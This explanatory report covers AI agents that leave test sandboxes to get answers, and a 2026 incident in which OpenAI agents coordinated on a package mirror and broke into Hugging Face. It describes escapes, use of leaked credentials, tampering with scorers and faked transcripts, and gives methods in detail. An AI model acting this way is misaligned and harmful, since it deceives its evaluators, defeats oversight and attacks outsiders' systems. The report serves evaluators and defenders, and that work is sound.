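# AI agents that leave the test sandbox to look for answers: reported incidents, causes and defences

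## What is an evaluation sandbox, and where are a test's answers kept?

An evaluation sandbox is a closed computer environment in which AI developers and outside testers run an AI agent to find out what it can do. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task in many steps. Because an agent can write and run programs, testers use the sandbox to limit what it can read, change and reach. These limits protect other people's computers and also the test itself, because the answers to an automatically marked test must be stored on some machine. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for material that would help them pass.

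### One task from start to score

In an invented example, a small open-source library counts the working days between two dates but mishandles leap years. For Monday 26 February to Friday 1 March 2024, it returns 4 instead of 5. The maintainers later fixed the bug. To create a task for a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), a developer takes the version from just before the fix and asks agents to fix the bug again. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, does this with real bugs in popular Python projects, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains.

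*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four things a task's author must supply for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks: a written instruction, a container to work in, a set of tests, and a reference solution. The agent doesn't need the reference solution, but Anthropic recommends writing one because it proves that the task can be solved and that the solution passes the tests. A carefully made task therefore comes with an answer key. The term covers any material that reveals how to pass, including the hidden tests and their expected outputs.

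The harness, the software that gives the agent its instructions and tools and records what it does, now starts a container that holds the faulty library. A container isolates a program so that it can access only its own files and processes. The language model itself usually runs elsewhere. In Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the model requests a command, the harness sends it to the sandbox, and the output goes back to the model, as AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes. So a sandbox confines the effects of a model's commands. When an agent "escapes", those commands have normally reached a machine that they should not reach, while the model stays on the same servers.

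In the example, the agent opens the source code, reproduces the wrong answer of 4, finds that the function skips 29 February, edits it, tries a few dates and reports that it has finished. The harness adds the hidden tests only after that report. They call the function on a dozen pairs of dates and compare the results with stored numbers, including the correct answer of 5. Terminal-Bench uses the same order so that the agent cannot read the tests while it works, according to *MetaPI* (2026). The scorer, the program or model that decides whether the agent has passed, returns a pass or a fail. The harness then saves the transcript, a record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and outputs.

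Adding the tests only after the agent has stopped work gives limited protection. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) points out that the tests run the agent's own code, often in the container the agent has been modifying, so the agent can still act through that code. A scorer that checks only results also cannot distinguish a repaired function from one that simply returns the expected answer, 5, for the week being tested.

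### Where the answer might lie

The number 5, or the repair that produces it, could be in at least six places, the nearest of which is the container. If a task's author copies the whole task folder into the container, the agent can read the tests and the reference solution. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited runs from 15 agent benchmarks and found a software-repair task in which the agent could read both the hidden tests and the project's repaired code.

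Answers can also remain in the version history, which is easier to overlook. Programmers keep code in a system that records every change, and a test author who resets the library to a version from the week before the repair may leave the later changes in that record. Users of SWE-bench Verified found agents reading such changes. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, then searched its own transcripts and saw Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 reading later changes, though never the one that fixed the fault it was working on.

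The harness's logs are stored outside the container, on the tester's machine. The transcript of an earlier run that passed contains a working repair, and the scorer's output may show the expected 5 beside the 4 it received. The agent is not supposed to read these logs, but a careless setting can give it access. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the risk with a fictional benchmark that stores its answers on the host, the machine that runs the containers. The agent in the example finds a management interface that the container should not have exposed, reads the answers from the host, and gets full marks without analysing any of the programs.

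Sandboxes may also share a service, such as a package mirror, an internal server that supplies software packages. If the date library needs another package to run, the tester can provide it through the mirror instead of connecting every sandbox to the internet. The mirror may well also hold a newer release of the library the agent is meant to repair. CAISI found that OpenAI's o3 had done the equivalent over the open internet, installing the latest release of a library and reading the fix in its source code. If agents can write to the mirror as well as read from it, one agent can leave its solution there for the next. OpenAI found that its agents had used a package mirror to leave messages for one another.

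The most obvious place to find answers is a public web page. The date project's own site shows the repair and the discussion around it, and the benchmark's site may show the tests. The last possible place is another organisation's private storage, such as a closed dataset that the benchmark's author keeps with a hosting company. An agent without permission can reach it only by breaking in or using someone else's credentials, and the owner of the storage may have no part in the test.

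### Two barriers

A sandbox needs one barrier between the agent and the answers, so that the score is valid, and another between the agent and the outside world, to protect everyone else. Houlamy and colleagues treat these two kinds of isolation as separate goals in SplitBench, their system for grading coding agents. The agent and grader run in separate environments, and an access policy limits which network destinations the agent may reach.

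The barrier around the sandbox and the barrier around the answers can each fail while the other holds. CAISI discovered that the solution to a task in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, had accidentally been left in a configuration file inside the test environment, where agents found it. An agent can use such a file without an internet connection and without harming any outsider, but its pass doesn't show that it can solve the task.

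If the date task's answers are kept on a separate machine but the agent has open internet access, it may repair the function honestly and pass, but also pester the library's maintainers or upload a broken package for others to install. AISI's *Incident Report* concerns this kind of harm to outsiders. AISI deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to learn what someone could misuse them for. In July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation, and AISI found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Whether the answer key was secure made no difference to those affected.

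When a test's answer is on a public web page, only the limit on the agent's network connection keeps the agent from the answer, so a single failure both invalidates the score and exposes outsiders. Testers can also misjudge how closed a sandbox is. A sandbox has outbound access if it can reach outside systems by any path, whether directly or through another service. A package mirror can provide such a path because it has to fetch its packages from somewhere. OpenAI's sandboxes had no internet connection of their own, but the mirror did, and agents made it send requests for them.

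How hard a sandbox is to escape depends partly on the type of isolation. Containers on one machine share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel still has another layer to get through. According to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers container separation generally too weak to serve as a strong security boundary by itself and recommends virtual machines as a bare minimum. Much open-source agent software still uses plain containers for speed and compatibility.

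### Four acts that news reports mix

Reports of agents that "cheat" or "break out" can describe four different things. In the mildest case, the agent comes across the answer while using a tool it is allowed to use. For example, if the date agent has web search and looks up how leap years affect working days, it may land on the project's page, which shows the full repair. The agent has broken no rule, but its score is misleading. Shao and colleagues note more generally that ordinary search or file reading can comply fully with the rules and still invalidate the measurement.

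Whether this is cheating depends on the definition. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a CAISI study by Hamin and Edelman, counts any case in which a model exploits a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the task actually works. The study's introduction, NIST's *Background*, sets aside whether the model should have known better. AISI counts only actions that are out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed. The date agent's lucky search could count as cheating under CAISI's definition but probably not under AISI's, so published cheating rates may not be comparable if they use different definitions.

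An agent may instead cross a barrier to get the answer, for example by using a flaw in the sandbox to read the tester's logs. OpenAI describes an agent that was given the task of recreating a software package. It exploited an unknown flaw in its testing interface, copied the original package into its submission and received a high reward. Some cases fall between this and permitted search. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 used its web tools to find the encrypted answer file of BrowseComp, a web research benchmark. The encryption was a weak barrier because the file and its password were both public, and the model only had to put them together.

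An agent that tampers with the scorer doesn't need the answer. The date agent could modify the test program to report a pass whatever the function returns. In practice, agents often both take the answer and tamper with the scorer. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how o3 did this when asked to write a fast program. The code it submitted fetched the correct result that the scoring system had already calculated, and disabled the mechanism that would have measured the true running time.

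All of this is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend, though usage of the term varies somewhat. CAISI calls it "solution contamination" when the agent gets hold of the answer and "grader gaming" when it exploits the scorer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) classes answers found by browsing as contamination and reserves "reward hacking" for shortcuts in the task or the scorer.

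Marchand and colleagues built SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks that instruct an agent to get out of a container. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so an agent that succeeds is still confined. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. This shows that the model can escape when told to, but not whether it would leave a sandbox uninvited. During development, models also got out by routes the builders had not planned, including the use of default login credentials left in the virtual machine.

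### Capture-the-flag tests and the missing safeguards

SandboxEscapeBench is modelled on capture-the-flag contests, in which human hackers attack a deliberately vulnerable system to obtain a secret string, the flag. Testers like the format because a program can score it by comparing two strings. But the flag is a one-line answer key, and submitting it proves only that the agent has the string, not how the agent got it. CAISI found o3 and GPT-5 submitting flags copied from walkthroughs on the web.

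ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July 2026, has a more elaborate check. Each of its 898 tasks supplies a real program with a known flaw and an input that triggers the flaw, and the agent has to turn that input into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes how the environment generates a flag and stores it where the agent can read it only by running code with privileges it should not have. Capturing the flag is necessary but not sufficient for a pass, because a second AI agent also examines the transcript to see whether the attack used the intended flaw.

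Publicly available models usually have safeguards against this sort of work. Developers train them to refuse dangerous requests and run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block such requests. In a test of hacking ability, a refusal looks the same as a failure. GPT-5.2 refused 4 of the 18 escape tasks at the outset, and Marchand and colleagues found refusal-like language later on in about 46% of its runs. Such a score is a poor measure of what the model could do for an attacker who had got round the safeguards, which developers need to know when deciding how strong the safeguards must be. OpenAI (2026) therefore ran its evaluation without the classifiers it uses in its products, to estimate the models' maximum ability, and Wang and colleagues also disabled safeguards for their main experiments.

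When testers switch off a model's filter on hacking requests, the sandbox has to do more to contain the agent. Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish inner protections, which constrain the agent's behaviour through its training, from outer protections, which are built into the test environment. The rest of the model's training may still keep the agent to its task, but a tester measuring attacking skill can hardly rely on it. The researchers conclude that the environment must be more secure than the target. If the target is a well-vetted cryptographic library and the test runs on an average Linux machine, the agent may find it easier to escape the container than to find the flaw.

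## Where have agents gone looking for answers?

Almost two years before the Hugging Face incident, an OpenAI model obtained a flag through the machine running its test, according to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, published in September 2024. The model was a research version of o1-preview that lacked some of the released version's safety training. In a capture-the-flag challenge, it had to find and exploit a flaw in a program running in another container. A bug in OpenAI's test infrastructure had stopped that container from starting, which made this an impossible task, meaning one that, by design or by mistake, an agent cannot solve in the intended way.

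The model couldn't connect to its target, treated this as a possible network fault and searched the test network for the missing container. It found the control interface of the host's container software, which a configuration mistake had left accessible. The model used that interface to find the broken container and briefly tried to diagnose why it hadn't started. When that failed, it started an altered copy that wrote the flag to a log, then read the flag there.

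This took little hacking skill, because anyone who controls a host's containers can read what is in them. The released o1-preview, which performed about as well as the research version, solved 43% of OpenAI's high-school-level hacking challenges, none of the college-level ones and about 7% of the professional ones, with 12 attempts at each.

OpenAI called the behaviour benign and compared it to ordinary system administration. It also saw elements of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and access. The model gained access to the host when its goal proved impossible, and used that access to reach the goal another way. Both descriptions fit the run. The model tried to repair the test first, but a human contestant who couldn't repair it would probably have told the organisers. OpenAI added that its infrastructure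 had stayed secure, and that its security did not depend on the barrier between container and host or on the virtual machine around them.

An unexpected solution can be legitimate. Most of the solutions that o1-preview and o1-mini found in these contests were shortcuts that the organisers hadn't foreseen. In one challenge, a simple Python technique worked in place of the advanced one the organisers had in mind. A model that takes such a shortcut has still solved the challenge, whereas the model that read the flag in a log never attacked the program it was supposed to attack.

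### Fixes left in the version history

In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified caught agents reading later fixes without leaving their containers. The benchmark's builders had written code to remove the later history and believed it was sufficient, but some of it remained, so they patched the code.

Other benchmarks built in the same way had the same weakness. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes how their team ran into it at Poolside, which develops coding models. One Monday the team found that a version of its Laguna M.1 model, still in training, had gained 20% over the weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark made from real software problems. The score of about 64% would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much bigger models. The team became suspicious because the model's results on other benchmarks had not jumped.

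The agent had been reading the answers in the version history. In one published transcript, it looked for related changes that "might give us a reference implementation", found the later fix and wrote, "This is exactly what we need!" It did not try to hide this, and Poolside had not yet told it not to use the history.

Poolside found the same fault in Multi-SWE-bench and in the code that builds SWE-PolyBench's containers, although the published containers were clean. SWE-bench Multilingual had a milder version because its builders had removed the project's other branches but left release labels that could lead an agent to later code. Poolside removed the later history from its own copies and sent corrections to Scale AI, which built SWE-Bench Pro, and to the developers of Harbor, a harness that runs many benchmarks. In tests by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, the harness deletes the whole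 history before the agent starts and restores it only for scoring.

Poolside also tried telling the agent not to cheat by using online solutions or by copying from other parts of the project's history. In early tests on the version of Laguna M.1 that was especially prone to cheating, the instruction measurably reduced the behaviour but did not end it. An agent that copies a fix after being told not to can hardly have misunderstood what the test allows, though it may be bad at following instructions.

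### Logs, channels and package services at DeepSeek

A company that trains and tests agents on a large scale needs extensive infrastructure around each container, which can also hold answers. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, describe the sandbox platform of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. One unit of the platform, about 160 machines, runs around 3 million sandboxes a day. DeepSeek has used it to train and evaluate its models from V3.2 to V4.1, so an agent that finds an answer there can distort a model's training as well as its test score.

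Most of these sandboxes contain a helper program that carries out commands for the training or testing software and keeps a log. Agents searched the logs for leaked answers. They also sent the helper forged requests that appeared to come from the software in charge of the run. Some tried to replace the command-line program the helper relied on, which might have let them skip checks or slip commands into later sessions. Huang and colleagues present these as attempts and do not say whether any of them turned up an answer, how often agents behaved this way, or which models were involved.

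There was some reason to expect leftover answers in the sandbox, because DeepSeek uses agents to build its test environments as well as to take the tests. A builder agent sets up a task in a sandbox, and the platform saves the result as a template for later runs. If the builder leaves a reference answer behind, every agent that starts from that template could find it. DeepSeek therefore gives builders and tested agents separate accounts and deletes the builder's leftover files before saving the template.

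DeepSeek also added access controls that kept agents away from the helper's logs and channels. One agent then tried to get round the controls with a low-level operation that exchanges the stored contents of two files. If it had worked, the agent could have read a protected file through one it was allowed to open. Instead, as a side effect, the attempt corrupted the filesystem's records and forced the filesystem to shut down.

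Other agents on the platform caused damage without looking for answers, so a crash alone is weak evidence of what an agent was trying to do. One agent searched every file on the system for a piece of text and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another was supposed to send attack commands to a separate virtual machine but ran them in its own container, which also crashed the kernel. A third started a program that prints without end, and the platform saved tens of gigabytes of its output.

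Agents also looked outside their sandboxes for code that already solved the task. They scanned for reachable package mirrors, used a package service to fetch code hosted on GitHub, and installed newer releases of packages, as OpenAI's o3 had done in CAISI's tests. Huang and colleagues conclude that checking an agent's final output cannot reliably show whether it solved the task as intended.

A sandbox that its operators call offline may still have a connection through the service that runs the model, because the sandbox has to receive the model's commands and send back the results.

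### Answers on the public web

After Poolside removed the later history from its test containers, its agent tried to download the original projects from GitHub. The team blocked GitHub, which helped with the SWE-bench family of tests but caused problems with others, because the software that sets up and scores the tasks also downloads from GitHub. Agents then tried web archives, package registries and another code-hosting site. Adams and colleagues say that not all of these attempts succeeded, but they were troubled by how widely the agents searched.

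Some of the searches were hard to classify as cheating or not. In a Terminal-Bench task about computer graphics, the agent found a small program for a similar problem on the programmer's website and used ideas from it without copying it directly. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating, because recognising that a new problem resembles a solved one is a large part of software engineering. They are more critical of a run by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The model was asked to work out the moves in a video of the text adventure game *Zork I*, and searched for them on a website for people who complete games as fast as possible.

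Closing off the web is even harder in BrowseComp, which consists entirely of finding obscure facts online. According to Anthropic's account, reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted the answer file in two of the 1,266 tasks. The model worked in a team of agents and began by searching as intended. In one case it processed about 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, across a dozen languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it began to treat the question's odd specificity as a sign that it might have been written for a test.

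The model then went through a list of known benchmarks. It compared its question with 122 from a test called GAIA, ruled that test out and eventually identified BrowseComp. Its web tool couldn't read the first copy of the answer file it found, so it located a public copy on Hugging Face, which gave it the answers to all 1,266 questions. In one of the two tasks it confirmed the answer with an ordinary search before submitting it, and in the other it submitted the answer directly.

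Opus 4.6 tried the same approach in 16 other tasks and failed, for instance because a site required a login or the file was in the wrong format. In four cases the model abandoned the original question to search for the benchmark and never gave a usable answer. Anthropic does not regard the behaviour as a security problem, since it had placed no limits on the model's searches. But it said the episode raised concerns about how far a model might go to complete a task.

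The effect on the score was small. Anthropic later improved its detection and flagged 11 unintended solutions in the run that used teams of agents. When it blocked the pages that leaked answers and reran those 11 tasks, the model still got eight right, and the corrected score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Frontier Security, a US start-up, did not intend to give its agent web access when it tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on defensive cybersecurity tasks. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the model probed its surroundings and found that the sandbox let some traffic out, including connections to GitHub. It then downloaded the benchmark's official repository and searched the files for solutions. Because the answers were on a public site, the model did not need to hack anyone to get them, and The Next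 Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that it did not.

Frontier had built the sandbox with Inspect, AISI's testing framework, and attributed the leak to the network settings. AISI told the magazine *WIRED* that the company's claims were "inaccurate and irresponsible" and that users are responsible for configuring Inspect for their needs. In *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案*, the Chinese technology writer 衡宇 (2026) reports Frontier's reply that it had used the default settings unchanged. Both could be right, because default settings may leave a connection open, and a tester who needs a closed sandbox has to check that it is closed.

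Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, also said Kimi K3's use of the leak suggested that it lacked the internal guardrails of other leading models. One leaky sandbox is weak evidence for that comparison, especially as Opus 4.6 also took test answers that it could reach. Frontier itself warned, according to The Next Web, that any capable model with a command line will probe for the same leaks, which weakens the case that Kimi K3 is unusual. Neither The Next Web nor Ticong mentions any instruction to stay offline, so it is unclear whether the model broke a rule.

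Frontier's claim about availability is better supported. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. The American models that had recently broken out of tests were either unreleased or running with safeguards the testers had deliberately lowered.

### A way round a closed network

In April 2026, a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported on an agent that got around a working barrier. In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Park and Gleason tested whether an off-the-shelf agent could build a complete attack on a financial program that runs on a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.4. Their 20 test cases came from real incidents on the Ethereum blockchain in which attackers had manipulated prices. For each case, the agent received the address of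 a vulnerable program and a point in the blockchain's history, and it passed if its attack made more than $100 on a simulated copy of the blockchain.

On the first attempt, the agent passed 10 of the 20 cases, which impressed Park and Gleason until they checked how it had done so. They had given it access to a public database to fetch the programs' source code, but the database also lists transactions. The agent had looked up later ones, including the original attacks, and used them as a guide. The researchers then limited the database to source code, held the simulated blockchain at the chosen date and blocked all other outside connections. This time the agent passed only 2 of the 20 cases, so most of its earlier success probably depended on seeing the real attacks.

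The improved sandbox also had a gap. In one case, the target's source code was unavailable and the agent was struggling to analyse the compiled program. The simulated blockchain ran on a local server that drew its data from an outside provider. The agent found the provider's address and access key in the server's settings and tried to connect directly, but the firewall stopped it. It then used a debugging function to move the server forward to a later date and read the record of the real attack. Finally, it set the server back to the original date and wrote a successful attack.

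Park and Gleason call this an escape, although the firewall worked and the agent never connected to the outside itself. The server was allowed to fetch data from the provider, and the agent was allowed to give the server instructions. Nobody had expected the agent to use those instructions to change the date. The researchers later added a filter between the agent and the server, which accepts ordinary queries and rejects calls to the debugging functions.

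### What the cases have in common

Few of these agents bypassed a working access control. OpenAI had left the host's control interface open, SWE-bench's repository history contained fixes, and Frontier's sandbox had a connection that its owners didn't know about. The web access in BrowseComp was deliberate, and the password to its answer file was public. Agents at Poolside, DeepSeek and a16z crypto, however, ran into a working access control and then looked for another way to the answers. The attempt at DeepSeek failed, the one at a16z crypto succeeded, and Poolside's agents had mixed results.

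Agents that got beyond their containers' limits often did so through a program with wider permissions. OpenAI's model used the host's container software, DeepSeek's agents used package services, and the agent at a16z crypto used the blockchain server. A firewall that checks only where the agent itself connects will miss this, because the outside connection comes from another program that legitimately needs outside access.

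Three of the agents looked for the answer after the intended route had failed or stalled. The target of OpenAI's model was down, Opus 4.6 had run hundreds of fruitless searches, and the agent at a16z crypto had no source code to read. The accounts of Laguna M.1 and Kimi K3 include no such obstacle, so agents may also look for answers when they are not stuck.

The accounts come mostly from the organisations that ran the tests, which chose what to publish, so they are better evidence of what agents can do than of how often they do it. Still, the incidents don't seem to be isolated. AISI found that every model it put through its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

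The agents also differ in what they put at risk. Most spoiled only a score, and the one that shut down a filesystem at DeepSeek damaged its own developer's equipment. None is reported to have attacked an outsider. But The Next Web notes that by August 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all got out of test environments and broken into real companies' systems. 衡宇 reports that Anthropic found its cases by reviewing more than 140,000 cybersecurity tests, and that in one a model read a real organisation's production database.

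## What happened in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026?

Hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, which lasted several days. OpenAI's technical report calls it the first known case of a group of agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. The report covers the agents' actions on OpenAI's own systems, and Hugging Face has published two accounts of what happened on its servers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint inquiry with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds the agents' messages to one another and their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

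### ExploitGym and the sandbox around it

In ExploitGym, agents have to turn known flaws into working attacks. Wang and colleagues drew 520 of the 898 tasks from ordinary programs and code libraries, 185 from the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, and 193 from the Linux kernel. The program under attack runs separately from the agent's container, and the agent can ask a control server to restore it to a clean state.

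When Wang and colleagues allowed two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but the AI judge did not count 90 of them because the model had not used the flaw it was given. Some tasks may be impossible, because not every flaw lets an attacker take over a program. The researchers don't have a working attack for every task, so there was no complete set of solutions to steal.

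OpenAI ran the benchmark on its own computers. ExploitGym's maintainers were not involved, according to Hugging Face's timeline of the attack, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The containers had no direct internet connection, only access to a package mirror that OpenAI had set up using JFrog's Artifactory.

This design depended on the mirror doing nothing except fetching packages. It also connected supposedly isolated agents to the same service, and many of them logged in with the same credential.

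### Notes on the mirror, May to early July

Agents had begun misusing the mirror months before the intrusion, during training. According to OpenAI, an agent first wrote a file to it on April 20. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not reach, so it tried to make the mirror connect to the outside on its behalf. The attempt failed but left a file behind.

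On May 12, another agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its task. It reasoned that an agent in a different sandbox might have the file, and left a note on the mirror: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own, and the mirror gradually became a message board. The agents didn't have to bypass any barrier, because the shared credential already allowed them to write to the mirror. OpenAI had not expected them to use the mirror for conversation.

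The barrier to the internet failed on May 26. The mirror was supposed to contact only the package sources it needed, but agents used information on the board to make it send requests elsewhere for them. On the same day, agents with some web access in an unrelated research project found publicly exposed credentials belonging to six Hugging Face users. They used the credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a small program there that forwarded their web requests.

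OpenAI has found no evidence linking that episode to the July intrusion, but the episode shows that agents were already using strangers' credentials on Hugging Face more than six weeks earlier. One of them also searched the site for the missing protein file, reasoning that the test might have come from there.

On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights on the mirror. Its check on who could hold those rights failed, so an agent with only the shared credential could obtain full control. Another agent then created a permanent administrator account. Over the next eight days, agents ran their own commands on the mirror and used the board to exchange credentials and results. They overloaded the mirror, and it stopped working late on July 4.

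OpenAI's staff found the unauthorised account on July 5 while investigating the outage, and took the mirror offline. A rebuilt mirror was running early the next day. OpenAI stopped giving new workloads the shared credential, blocked the faulty functions and restricted the requests that agents could make. METR reports that the change also erased the old messages. However, part of the training of the internal research model that later drove most of the attack took place while the old board was in use, and wiping the mirror could not remove anything the model had learned from the board.

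### The restart and the new board

OpenAI cleared its experiments to resume on July 7. Researchers launched several large ExploitGym runs with at least tens of thousands of agents in total, and gave some of them enough budget to work for days. No agent had an approved way to contact the others.

At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents reached the public internet again and opened an open-source project's bug tracker. OpenAI had fixed the flaw that granted administrator rights, but undiscovered flaws in the mirror still let agents connect through it.

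An agent with an impossible task started the new message board. The flaw it had to exploit affected only data that the program then discarded, so no attack could use it to reach the flag. The agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, had found that it could create folders on the mirror and had noticed signs of other agents there. After about seven hours, it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas.

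According to OpenAI's timeline, the new board started at 16:01 UTC on July 8. METR puts the first message at about 23:00, possibly because OpenAI counts the first folder and METR counts the first folder meant for other agents to read. Some agents had started another board elsewhere on the mirror a few hours before, but it never became as popular.

Agents needed no special access to join the message board, because the permissions for installing packages also let them create a folder. As METR understands it, JFrog's software is not designed to hide users' activity from one another. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

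By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched, and most of those that looked for a way to cheat had impossible tasks.

METR's counts are estimates. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens long. They left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and say they might not have noticed if it had misled them. They also checked a random sample of board messages against the transcripts and concluded that they had identified the agents behind well over 95% of the activity. The counts of agents are therefore probably more reliable than the descriptions of what particular agents were thinking.

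Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the flag for any task. METR believes that submitting it would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI had not switched on the judge that Wang and colleagues use. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to check how they had got the flag, so much of what they did next was meant to get past that check.

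### Ways out to the internet

On July 9, two agents separately broke out of their containers and took control of the virtual machines around them. The second agent tried to connect to the internet from its virtual machine, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then went through the mirror, which those controls allowed to make outside connections.

By then, other agents had found a more convenient route. The mirror could handle only some kinds of request, but agents had used it to reach an application for CyberGym, another hacking benchmark. A customer of the cloud company Modal was running this application on the public internet without requiring a login. Agents took over the customer's container, where they could run any program and had an open internet connection. Modal says that its platform and the isolation between its customers were not breached.

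This container became the base for the attack on Hugging Face. The agents also stored files in an account on another company's service, using a credential that had leaked onto a public website. They were already using other people's accounts and computers two days before they broke into Hugging Face. In its July statements, OpenAI said agents used four accounts on four outside services during the incident, two of them only to read data.

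### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget joined the board. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and let it take over. The new agent became the board's main coordinator, and METR estimates that it sent around 10% of all work assignments during its active periods. The recipients often passed parts of their work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that could be traced back to the new agent.

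The agents put most of this work into making an illegitimate pass look legitimate. Some tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with vulnerable versions. Others tried to falsify their transcripts or interfere with the scorer. Agents with identical tasks sometimes formed teams.

So many agents were changing the same files that they needed rules. They gave each shared file an owner and announced a "HOLD" when others should leave something alone. In one team, only one agent was supposed to update a replacement program stored on the mirror. When the program disappeared and its owner did not respond, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the program from a copy. The owner later thanked the teammate. Another agent gave others on the board about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, got no reply and went ahead.

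Anyone on the board could also post under any name. On July 13, an agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody had approved. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically so readers could check who sent them. At least 19 agents adopted signatures, although one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it.

The agents were impressively organised, but their main project did not succeed in the period METR studied. They built replacements for many of the target programs and loaded them onto the mirror. METR never saw the test system use a replacement instead of the original.

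Some of the agents' experiments required an agent to risk its own task. For example, the scorer starts only after an agent has stopped, so to learn about it, an agent had to leave something in its sandbox that would report to the board. The agent would gain nothing, and a fault might spoil its score. Other experiments required an agent to shut down the program it was supposed to attack, to see whether a replacement would appear. If none did, the agent could no longer finish its task.

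The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers for these experiments. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and put pressure on those that considered themselves "poisoned". These agents had already seen their flag and believed the judge would find it in their transcripts and fail them whatever they did next. One of them promised to shut down its target and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had no score left to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. The agent that had made the promise eventually reasoned, "We'll honor", though METR did not confirm that it went through with the experiment.

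Not every agent was willing to take the risk. The agent that first suggested leaving something behind to report on the scorer removed its own device minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its own task to be greater than the benefit to the others. Agents that already expected to fail had less reason to refuse.

That calculation does not explain all of the cooperation. Agents regularly shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and METR did not see them trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. Many wrote that they wanted to help their "peers" or the "collective". An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, which may have carried over to the board.

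The volunteers learned little from their risky experiments. One revealed the beginning of the command that starts the scorer. In another, an agent tried to force its sandbox to reset and never came back, and the other agents warned against repeating it.

### Into Hugging Face

PHASEONE10841 also started the search for a way into Hugging Face. On the morning of July 9, it found a dataset there containing another model's attempts at CyberGym, but the dataset's owner had to approve each reader. It asked on the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials.

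A day later, an agent found 14 credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face. They belonged to users of the site and let anyone who had them upload material. The agent checked that they worked and shared them on the board. None of Hugging Face's barriers had failed at this stage, because the credentials were already public. Other agents spent the day trying to open their own accounts and asking dataset owners for access, which a few agents got.

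Hugging Face's servers process the datasets that users upload, and should have kept each dataset from accessing anything beyond its own contents. In the early hours of July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused a server to return its private settings, including credentials for the production systems that run Hugging Face's live service. Within half an hour, the credentials were on the board.

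Agents began to drop their other projects. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that more than 90% soon joined in. About 700 agents took part in total. By that afternoon, roughly 60% of the board's messages and files concerned Hugging Face.

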